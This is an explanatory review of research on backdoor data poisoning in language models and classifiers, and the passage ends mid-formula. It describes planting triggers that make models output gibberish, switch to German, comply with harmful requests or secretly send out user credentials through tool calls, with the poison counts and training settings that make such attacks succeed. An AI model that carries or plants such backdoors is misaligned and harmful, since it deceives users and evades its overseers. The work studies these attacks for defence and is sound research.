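# Why triggered and narrow data poisoning needs so few examples in large neural networks

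## Poisoning goals and how their cost is counted

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples, and ordinary training on them changes the model's behavior without the attacker touching the finished model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers now mostly study the poisoning of image classifiers and large language models. Much of the text used to train language models comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

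### Training, triggers and backdoors

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes each setting of the weights as a different classifier, and training is the search for a good setting. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. The training program draws a small random batch of examples, measures how wrong the network's outputs on them are (the loss), and works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in those directions and draws the next batch. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text, and the output is a prediction of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

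A poisoned example enters this procedure like any other. If poisoned examples make up a fraction π of a batch, the step follows the average

(1 − π) × g_clean + π × g_poison,

where g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients (the directions of change just described) of the clean and the poisoned examples.

Suppose an attacker slips documents into a mostly English corpus, and each one begins in English, contains a certain rare phrase, and continues in German. A model trained on that corpus may learn to switch to German whenever the phrase appears, and otherwise write English as before. The phrase is the trigger, and the switch is a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted this kind of backdoor in Pythia, an open language model with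 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its training from a checkpoint halfway through. The behaviour is harmless, and experimenters can measure it directly during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. In BadNets, an earlier attack on image classifiers (2017), Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch.

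### Triggered, narrow and broad goals

The number of examples an attacker must poison depends a good deal on the attacker's goal. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes these goals by separating the inputs on which the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour from those on which he wants to leave it alone.

With a triggered goal, the attacker wants the model to behave normally on all ordinary inputs but differently when the trigger is added to them. The backdoor therefore has to generalize. The German switch should work on any prompt that includes the phrase, even if no poisoned document contained that prompt. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out that someone also has to add the trigger to the input after training, when the model is in use.

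An attacker with a narrow goal wants to change the model's output on one input, one fact or a small set of inputs, and nowhere else. For example, the attacker may want a classifier to mislabel one particular photograph. This requires no trigger, and the attacker doesn't have to be present when the model is used, because the targeted input is an ordinary one that the model will receive anyway. Most of the literature calls this a targeted attack.

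A broad poisoning goal is to change behaviour on ordinary inputs in general, most often by lowering overall accuracy, so the attacker has little or no normal behaviour to preserve. NIST calls this an availability attack and gives the example of an early attack on spam filters. The attackers generated spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail, so the filter learned to treat those words as suspicious and began to block legitimate messages. Standard performance tests reveal this kind of damage, but they can miss a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger has no reason to include it.

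In both triggered and narrow goals, the behaviour the attacker wants depends on a condition that ordinary inputs seldom meet, so we call both conditional goals. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) reports the usual finding that availability attacks, which every clean example counteracts, often need to poison a large proportion of the training data, while targeted and backdoor attacks generally need to poison less.

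Narrow and broad poisoning differ by degree. An attacker may target a whole subpopulation, such as all the records in a dataset that share a few attributes. According to NIST, such attacks need a small number of poisoned examples, but that number is proportional to the size of the subpopulation. So even a narrow attack needs more poisoned examples as the set of targeted inputs grows.

### Count and fraction

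The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples used in an attack. The poison fraction is that number divided by the total number of training examples, including the poisoned ones. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) defines its poisoning rate this way. Within a single training run, either measure determines the other, but the same count gives different fractions in runs of different sizes. For example, 250 poisoned examples are 2.5% of a training set of 10,000 and 0.000025% of a training set of a billion.

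The choice of measure matters because forecasts differ depending on whether the percentage of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents determines an attack's success. Souly and colleagues recount that earlier work on poisoning pretraining data assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, for example 0.1%. Their smallest model trains on about 12 billion tokens and their largest on about 260 billion, and a poisoned document in their experiments averages 1,680 tokens. At 0.1%, the attacker would need roughly 7,000 such documents against the small model and about 155,000 against the large one. More training data therefore makes poisoning harder if success depends on the percentage. If it depends on the number of documents, more data gives no protection and may even help the attacker, who has more places to hide the same few documents.

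Papers also use different denominators for the poisoned fraction. For text, it can be a share of documents or of tokens, and the two differ when poisoned documents are longer or shorter than the rest. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a problem with two equally common classes in which the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class, so a π of 1% is 0.5% of the whole training set. The same fraction also gives different counts on datasets of different sizes. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences on image classifiers, tests five fractions from 0.1% to 10%. These come to between 50 and 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and to twice as many on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000. Raising the fraction while the dataset stays the same size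 raises the count in proportion, so an experiment must also vary the amount of clean data to separate their effects.

Counts of poisoned examples from image experiments cannot be compared directly with counts from text, because the models repeat their training data to different degrees. Image classifiers usually train on the same dataset many times, so 50 poisoned images over 100 passes make 5,000 exposures. Language models process most pretraining documents about once, so 50 poisoned documents usually make about 50 exposures.

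### When an attack has succeeded

Two further numbers say whether an attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs (or, for a narrow goal, of targeted inputs) on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is how well the poisoned model still does its ordinary task on inputs without the trigger. For a two-class problem, where a positive output f means the source class and a negative one the class the attacker prefers, Seddik and Seddik write them as probabilities:

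clean accuracy = ½ [P(f > 0 | clean source input) + P(f < 0 | clean target input)]

attack success rate = P(f < 0 | source input with trigger)

A successful backdoor needs both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy, since either is easy to maximize alone. A model that always writes German has a perfect attack success rate on the language switch but is useless as an English model, while an unpoisoned model has excellent clean accuracy but no backdoor. Wu and colleagues therefore plot each attack with the two rates as axes and put the attacker's optimum in the corner where both are high.

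In the language-switching experiments, clean accuracy is the percentage of generations without the trigger that stay in the original language. This is a good test of whether the backdoor activates without the trigger, but a model could pass it and still have become worse at English. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different phrase on which the model does *not* switch. This distinguishes a backdoor that responds to one phrase from one that responds to anything unusual.

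Even an unpoisoned model can have an attack success rate above zero. In the model of Seddik and Seddik, a classifier with a clean accuracy of about 93% and no poison in its training data still puts about 7% of triggered inputs in the attacker's class by mistake. If the trigger happens to make an input look more like the target class, the rate can be much higher without any poisoning, and they rightly decline to call this a backdoor. A poisoned model's attack success rate should therefore be compared with an unpoisoned model's rate on the same triggered inputs.

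The budget is the smallest number of poisoned examples that reaches a given success rate. Seddik and Seddik use the word differently. Their budget curve gives the smallest trigger *strength* that reaches a stated success rate at a given poison fraction, because an attacker can also make up for fewer poisoned examples with a more conspicuous trigger. The number of examples needed depends on the attack and on what the attacker is allowed to change. NIST notes that clean-label attacks, in which the attacker may alter an image but not its label, typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that can change labels freely.

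The poisoning budget also has no sharp threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make a language-model agent issue hidden calls to its software tools. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a model of about 4 billion parameters and counts a backdoor as installed when the attack success rate reaches 90%. At budgets near the boundary between failure and success, the run's random seed decided the outcome.

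### Overparameterized networks

A neural network is overparameterized, in the classical sense, when it has enough parameters to fit every training example, including examples with random labels. The term often simply means that a network has many more parameters than training examples, which is how *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines it.

The standard demonstration is by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained ordinary image classifiers on it with unchanged settings. The labels had no relation to the images, so a network could fit them only by memorizing individual images. A version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for each training image, reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On new images it scored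 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly, but it got about 86% of new images right. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

The same paper proves that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of values that describe each example. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, this is 103,072 parameters, a small fraction of the number in the Inception network. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. In the paper's experiments, for example, AlexNet failed to fit the random labels when it was trained with a standard penalty on large weights.

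Large language models do not fit the classical picture so neatly. Souly and colleagues trained theirs on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the data outnumber the parameters rather than the reverse. (A token is not an example in quite the way an image is, and text is highly repetitive, so the ratio alone does not settle whether such a model could fit all its data.)

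### The puzzle

For conditional goals, the number of poisoned examples needed seems to stay nearly fixed as the clean data grow. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest saw over twenty times more clean data than the smallest. In the smaller experiments in *SilentCall*, no backdoor installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 examples made up 49% of the training set, and grouping the runs by poisoned fraction showed no steady trend. The clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so *SilentCall* is better evidence that a high fraction does not make up for a low count than that the same count still works with far more clean data. It also shows that the number needed can differ between goals.

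A larger corpus makes 250 poisoned documents a smaller share of the training data, but it does not reduce their total weight in the updates over one pass. A pass through n examples in batches of B takes n/B steps, and if N of the examples are poisoned, they make up N/n of each batch on average. Multiplying the two gives a total weight of N/B, which does not depend on n. A larger corpus does add clean steps before, between and after the poisoned ones, so it is surprising that these steps neither prevent the attacker's behaviour from forming nor erase it.

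There are four proposed explanations. The first is spare capacity, meaning that a large network can fit the attacker's rule as well as the clean task without losing accuracy on the latter. The second is that networks memorize individual rare examples, so a handful of poisoned ones can fix the output on similar inputs. The third is feature learning, in which training changes the network's internal representation. On this account, the network learns the trigger quickly because, though rare, it perfectly predicts the attacker's output. The fourth is low interference, meaning that clean data rarely contain the trigger or the targeted input and so rarely push the weights against the attacker's behaviour.

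These explanations can all be true at once. Capacity concerns what the network can represent, the speed of feature learning concerns how training reaches that representation, and interference concerns how the clean data affect the process. For example, a network might use its spare capacity to memorize. Similarly, because a trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, it predicts the poisoned output perfectly and no clean example contradicts it.

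## How many poisoned examples are needed as clean data grow

Much of the older work on pretraining reveals little about how the number of poisoned examples needed changes as clean data grow, because the experimenters fixed the poison fraction. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had measurable effects after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. For the simplest attack, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish, 0.001% was enough. But as Souly and colleagues point out, all these models trained on the same number of tokens regardless of size, so a fixed fraction was also a fixed count.

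### Pretraining from scratch

Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They trained 72 language models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus and trained each version with three random seeds.

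The attack was the gibberish one. A poisoned document opens with a passage of ordinary text, continues with the trigger and ends in several hundred random tokens. If the backdoor works, the trigger causes a jump in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p_t is the probability that a model assigns to the t-th token given the ones before it. If each token is one of 50 equally likely candidates, the perplexity is 50. The team had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

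The attack failed in every configuration with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250. The margin was wide, since the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Poisoned documents seen when perplexity climbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 150–250 |
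| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 100–200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 100–125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 100–125 |

The last column comes from the training curves that Anthropic published with its own account of the study. Anthropic is an AI company where some of the researchers work.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the poisoned fraction of the training data determines whether an attack succeeds. When the 600-million-parameter model trained on half the usual data, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028% of its tokens, and the attack failed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a share 17 times smaller succeeded. Larger models might simply be easier to poison, which would hide the protective effect of their larger corpora. The runs with half and double the usual data separate the two factors by changing the amount of clean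 data while keeping the model the same. For the smallest model, the corpus ranged from 6 to 24 billion tokens, and perplexity climbed after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents at all three corpus sizes. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with perplexity climbing after 100 to 200 documents. Changing the amount of clean data over this fourfold range therefore had little effect on how many poisoned documents were needed.

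"Near-constant" is imprecise, though, because the team tried only three counts of poisoned documents. Each model needs somewhere between 100 and 250, so the number needed could have grown by a factor of almost 2.5 across the four sizes without changing any result. If that number grows as a power of the clean data, n^a, the exponent a is at most about 0.3, because the data rose about 22-fold and 22^0.3 is about 2.5. This rules out proportional growth (a = 1) and growth with the square root of the data, which would have multiplied the number needed by 4.7, but it does not rule out slow growth.

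The training curves show that in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, all four models began to respond after 20 to 25% of training, when they had seen 100 to 125 of those documents. In the runs with 250, where the poison was half as dense, the response began after about 110 documents in the 2-billion-parameter model, 140 to 150 in the two largest and 190 in the smallest. Dilution may therefore slightly increase the number of poisoned documents needed, although these figures are read off a graph, and each line is based on three runs. The smallest model had the highest poison fraction but also ended with the weakest backdoor. With 250 documents, its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. The runs with 100 documents ended just short of the counts at which models in the other runs began to respond, so 150 documents would quite possibly be enough for some of these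 models.

### Spreading the poison out and packing it together

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, resuming its training at batch 71,000 of 143,000. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. In a poisoned sequence, the trigger appears at a random position and a German translation replaces the 300 tokens after it, so most of the sequence is still ordinary text.

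In runs of 300 steps, the team varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, an average of about one to fifty poisoned sequences per batch. They plotted the attack success rate against the number of poisoned sequences the model had trained on so far, and the curves nearly coincided. At lower fractions, the model took longer and processed far more clean text before reaching a given success rate, but it needed about the same number of poisoned sequences. These runs covered a fiftyfold range of dilution, wider than in the main runs, and tested a more specific behaviour than gibberish.

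In one exception, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. The team tested shares of 10%, 25% and 50%, inserting a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing between poisoned batches did not change the number of examples needed.

Averaging within a batch may explain this. Raising the poisoned share of a batch from 10% to 50% makes the poison's contribution to that update five times as large, but the training program still computes all the gradients in the batch at the same weights. If the poison is instead spread over five batches at 10%, each update starts from weights that the previous one has already changed. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, but they leave the question open. If they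 are right, the total weight of the poison over a training run (the count divided by the batch size) is not quite the right quantity either, because it doesn't depend on how the poisoned examples are distributed among batches. The effect appears only when many poisoned examples share a batch, so an attacker whose few hundred documents are scattered through a web-scale corpus would rarely encounter it.

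The remaining Pythia experiment tested whether a model becomes harder to poison after seeing a great deal of clean text. The team took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (roughly 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and trained each on ten batches containing only poisoned sequences, at the same learning rate. All three reached a high success rate after four batches, or 4,096 poisoned sequences. With each checkpoint's original learning rate, they needed about the same number of batches, though the earliest checkpoint behaved more erratically. The test was too coarse to detect a difference of a few hundred examples between checkpoints, because each batch contained 1,024.

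### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen dataset, which makes it practical to vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training data contained ordinary instructions with answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful request and the trigger with a compliant answer. They trained each model for one pass through its data in batches of 32, repeated every setting five times, and used the median result.

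For a given number of poisoned examples, varying the total dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had almost no effect on the attack's success. The models still refused when the trigger was absent. One closely examined model was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The attack worked on 96% of triggered requests, and the model had 100% clean accuracy and 93% near-trigger accuracy.

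The team always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, so when the dataset grew a hundredfold, the added examples were ordinary instructions that do not directly teach a model whether to refuse a harmful request. The result is good evidence that *unrelated* clean data do not dilute the attack. It does not show what would happen if the refusals also grew a hundredfold while the number of poisoned examples stayed fixed.

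Dataset size also had little effect in the same experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune through an online interface. Poisoning GPT-3.5-turbo took more examples than poisoning Llama. The learning rate, model size or fine-tuning method could explain the difference, but Souly and colleagues could not determine the cause because OpenAI does not publish these details.

They also trained the German backdoor into GPT-3.5-turbo, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. The batch size was one, so each poisoned example had its own update and packing could not affect the result. Most settings had only two or three runs, and many of those with 100,000 examples had one, so a modest increase in the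 number of poisoned examples needed could easily go unnoticed.

In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) also found that a small number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor in safety classifiers, the models that screen requests for harmful content. The number needed stayed roughly constant across a fourfold range of training-set sizes.

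### Order and learning rate

In all these experiments except the checkpoint test, the poisoned examples were scattered among the clean data or appeared at regular intervals. Souly and colleagues also put the poisoned examples and their matching refusals in one block at the beginning or end of Llama's fine-tuning. Random mixing worked best. A block at the beginning was mostly ineffective because the clean fine-tuning that followed gradually removed the backdoor. A block at the end worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples.

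When there were very few poisoned examples, their position in fine-tuning mattered. Twenty were enough at the beginning but not at the end. The two runs differ only in whether the clean examples come after the poison or before it, so the clean fine-tuning must have made the model harder to poison. The comparison between dataset sizes also suggests this, since a block at the end needed fewer poisoned examples when the whole dataset had 1,000 examples than when it had 10,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that clean training moves the weights to a point where the poisoned behaviour is harder to learn.

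So in at least one setup, more clean data did raise the number of poisoned examples needed. With the Pythia checkpoints, however, two or four times as much earlier clean training made no visible difference. That test may have been too coarse, since it could not have detected an effect on the scale of 20 or 100 examples. Or fine-tuning on a narrow set of instructions may change a model in a way that further pretraining on varied text does not. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

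The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. It sets how far the weights move at each update, and OpenAI lets customers scale it with a multiplier. With 1,000 training examples and the German backdoor, raising the multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for more than 80% success from about 90 to 20. That is a factor of about 4.5, whereas a hundredfold change in clean data changed the number by a factor of less than two. Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates. A higher learning rate makes each poisoned example move the weights further, but the number needed did not fall in proportion, since a sixteenfold drop would have left about six.

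The effect of the poison's position in training also depends on the learning rate, which trainers often lower gradually over a run. When Souly and colleagues did this with Llama, randomly mixed poison worked about as well as before, but poison placed in a block at the end became much less effective because it arrived when the updates were smallest. A poison count therefore means little without the training settings, which the person training the model usually chooses and the attacker may not know.

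### Fitted formulas

Souly and colleagues also tried to put the relation between count, dataset size and success into an equation. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits the measurements. For Llama it returned

success = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the dataset size and β the poison count. With no poison the exponent is −1 and success is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so n^(−0.86^β) approaches 1 and success approaches 0.86.

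To find the count that gives a chosen success rate s, divide by 0.86 and take logarithms twice:

0.86^β = ln(0.86/s) / ln n

β = [ln(ln n) − ln(ln(0.86/s))] / 0.151

For 80% success, ln(0.86/0.8) is 0.072. With n = 1,000, ln n is 6.9, the ratio in the first line is 0.0105, and β is about 30. With n = 100,000, ln n is 11.5, the ratio is 0.0063, and β is about 34. The attack therefore needs only about four more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. If it needed a fixed fraction of the data, the count would have risen from 30 to 3,000. β depends on n only through ln(ln n), so squaring the dataset size from 1,000 to a million adds fewer than five poisoned examples.

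The individual numbers do not deserve much trust. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, the fitted formula is

success = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

and the same algebra gives 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 37 at n = 100,000. In the actual experiments the team needed between 50 and 90. That gap is difficult to square with the average error of less than one percentage point that they report for the fit. The Llama formula has a problem of its own, since it cannot produce a success rate above 86%, and one of their Llama models reached 96%.

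For Pythia, the formula is success = 0.0047^(0.37^β), which does not depend on n. It gives a 90% success rate at β = 4. That matches the four fully poisoned batches of the checkpoint test, so β apparently counts batches here, although the paper describes it as the number of poisoned samples.

The fitted formulas make the shape of the fine-tuning curves look more certain than it is. Souly and colleagues warn that a different range of data, or a different list of permitted operations, can lead to a different equation. They also selected for formulas that contain the dataset size, n, so its presence in the two fine-tuning fits is weak evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with n. Over three dataset sizes, a double logarithm, a very small power of n and a constant look nearly alike. They would diverge on a dataset of a billion examples, so these fits are not a reliable basis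 for predicting the count at that size. The fits do support the conclusion that the count hardly depends on n between 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

### A much higher threshold

*SilentCall* reached a similar conclusion about fractions but found very different counts. In this attack, a system date in 2026 triggers a hidden tool call that sends out the user's credentials alongside the command the user asked for. The 161 runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The attack counted as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, and success at that level became common only from about 1,000.

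Poisoning often succeeds, but not reliably. In one setting with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so no one could have identified the failed run from the ordinary training record. *SilentCall* therefore gives no installation probability for individual settings. If two of four runs succeed, the true probability could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

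Grouping the runs by poison fraction gives the following:

| Poisoned share of the training set | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

*SilentCall* does not count this as a steady trend, because the rate dips in the 35–45% group, whereas it rises without a dip when runs are grouped by count. But the dip is based on only 17 runs, and the rate plainly rises overall. We would expect that rise even if the fraction had no effect of its own, because the poison count varied more than a hundredfold and the clean data only fourfold, so a high fraction nearly always goes with a high count. The floor at 750 is stronger evidence, since it held even with the smallest clean set.

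Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers did not match the number of updates. Every run made two passes over its data in batches of 32. With 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples, a run had about 97 updates, and nearly half of each batch was poisoned. With 3,181 clean examples, it had about 246 updates, and a fifth of each batch was poisoned. The smallest datasets therefore had fewer updates in which to learn, as well as the high share of poison per batch that raised the number of poisoned examples needed in Pythia. These differences may partly explain why a high fraction of poison did not help.

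The balance of clean and poisoned data did affect whether the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger. Of the 63 runs that met the 90% standard, 36 had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and in 31 of those the model showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the other 27 runs, in which poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, stayed within that limit. Among the runs that met the standard with 795 clean examples, the median model sent out credentials on 94% of requests *without* the trigger. Such a model has learned the attacker's behaviour but hardly restricts it to the trigger, as a backdoor would. Clean data are therefore useful, up to a point, to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

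It is unclear why this attack needs a thousand examples when the GPT-3.5 one needs fewer than a hundred. The two differ in model, training method, behaviour and trigger, and no experiment has changed these one at a time. The trigger is one plausible reason. A rare phrase never occurs in the clean data, but every clean conversation in *SilentCall* also contains a date, so the model has to learn to add the extra command when the year is 2026 but not when it is 2025. *SilentCall* also made its poisoned conversations from these clean ones, so the two kinds are otherwise nearly the same.

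### What the designs leave open

In the main pretraining runs, model size and clean data grow together. Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer than one with 1.5 billion under the same training setup. If more clean data raises the count and a larger model lowers it, the two effects could cancel at 20 tokens per parameter, and the count would be constant partly because of that ratio. The runs with half and double the clean data limit how strong this cancellation can be, but they cover only a fourfold range and the two smaller models. The direct test would be to train a 600-million-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, which nobody in these studies did. The fine-tuning results make a strong cancellation less likely because those experiments kept the model fixed while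 the amount of data varied a hundredfold, but they started from models that had already finished pretraining.

The pretraining range also ends at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues beyond that. If the number of poisoned documents needed grew as n^0.3, which the pass-or-fail results barely exclude, a corpus a hundred times larger would need about four times as many, or roughly 1,000 where 250 had been enough. The number would then not be constant, but it would still be small for a determined attacker.

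Finally, the behaviours in the pretraining runs, random text and German, are simple to produce and recognize. The constant count may not carry over to backdoors that require more elaborate behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), for instance, a backdoor meant for agents fired on at most 1.4% of prompts when the poison made up 0.01% of the pretraining data or less.

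## Spare capacity in the model

The first of the four explanations for why so few poisoned examples are enough is that a large network has spare capacity to learn the attacker's rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines this capacity precisely and proves when it makes a backdoor possible.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum study a two-class problem. Clean inputs come from a probability distribution, and a true rule h* gives each input its correct label. The learner picks a classifier from a fixed collection H, such as all the classifiers that one network can represent as its weights vary. The attacker takes inputs from one class, adds a trigger that leaves their correct label unchanged, and puts them in the training set under the other label.

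Memorization capacity counts the extra decisions the learner can make freely while still getting the clean task right. It is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of inputs that H can memorize on top of h*. H can memorize a group of sets if, however we assign one of the two labels to each set, H contains a classifier that gives every input in each set its assigned label and agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability 1. The memorization capacity is never larger than the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way.

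For example, suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier divides this range into intervals with alternating labels. The true rule changes label four times, but the learner's classifiers may change label up to ten times. Relabelling a single point uses two changes, one into the new label and one back, so the six spare changes are enough to memorize three relabelled points. A clean input lands exactly on one of those points with probability zero, so the classifier still does the clean task perfectly.

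A backdoor needs a more specific kind of set, made up of all the inputs of one class with the trigger added. Manoj and Blum prove that some trigger gives the attacker a working backdoor if and only if the memorization capacity for sets of this kind is at least 1. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors in the same classifier, each with its own trigger and target label.

Capacity is zero, for instance, when the model can only separate classes with a flat boundary through the origin and clean inputs fill the space around the origin. Any boundary other than the true one then mislabels some fraction of clean inputs.

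The impossibility result rules out only a perfectly hidden backdoor. If a share μ of clean inputs looks triggered, a classifier that mislabels nearly all of them has a clean error of nearly μ. The attack then fails by the proof's standard, which requires a clean error below any chosen level. But if μ is one in a billion, nobody would notice the error.

### A linear classifier with unused directions

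Manoj and Blum's main example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. It is overparameterized in the sense that the input has d numbers, but the clean data lie in a subspace with s < d dimensions.

In a small case, let each input have three numbers, the last of which is always 0 in clean data. The true rule has weights (1, −1, 0), and clean inputs have scores between −5 and 5. The trigger changes the last number to 1, and the attacker wants a negative output. The weights (1, −1, −10) achieve this:

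clean input (4, 1, 0): 4 − 1 − 0 = 3, the same score as before

triggered input (4, 1, 1): 4 − 1 − 10 = −7

The new weight has no effect on clean inputs because it always multiplies zero. It lowers every triggered score by 10, which is enough to make even the highest clean score negative. In general, if w* holds the true weights and η is a trigger at right angles to the clean data, the backdoored weights are

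w = w* + c × t × η

where t is +1 or −1 for the attacker's class and c is a large enough number. Each of the d − s unused directions can carry its own trigger, so the memorization capacity is at least d − s.

The attacker does not need to know which directions are unused, because in a space of many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any small subspace. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger works with probability at least 1 − δ once d is on the order of s × log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the distance between clean inputs and the decision boundary.

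### From existence to a number of examples

The theorems also give a number of poisoned examples that is certain to be enough. It is of the order of

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker can tolerate failure. The amount of clean data does not appear. Manoj and Blum assume that the learner finds a classifier with no errors on the training set, including the poisoned examples. Such a classifier has passed a test on a random sample of triggered inputs, and if the sample is large enough, it will also do what the attacker wants on most new ones. The number of clean examples it fits at the same time makes no difference to this argument. Manoj and Blum pointed out that a vanishing fraction of poison can therefore succeed if the count is high enough, four years before Souly and colleagues measured this in pretraining.

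But for a neural network, the guaranteed number is enormous. The theorem of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues implies that a simple two-layer network can have a VC dimension of at least about half its number of parameters. This lower bound is about 820,000 for a two-layer network with as many parameters as the Inception network they trained on CIFAR-10. To meet the guarantee, the attacker would have to add about a million poisoned images to a dataset of 50,000. The guaranteed number also grows with the size of the network, while the measured counts do not.

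This number is only an upper limit, and the theory provides no matching lower one. The theorems therefore show whether a backdoor can exist, but give little information about how many examples it takes to train one. A network with enough capacity to learn the attacker's rule may also have enough to memorize every poisoned image separately, without using the trigger. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the first is a backdoor. When there are fewer examples than the guarantee requires, capacity alone does not determine which solution gradient descent will reach.

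### Counting bits

For language models, we can make a rough comparison between the room a backdoor needs and the room there is. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens contain no general pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The number of bits it has stored is

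N × S × log₂ V − (bits needed to encode the data with the trained model's help)

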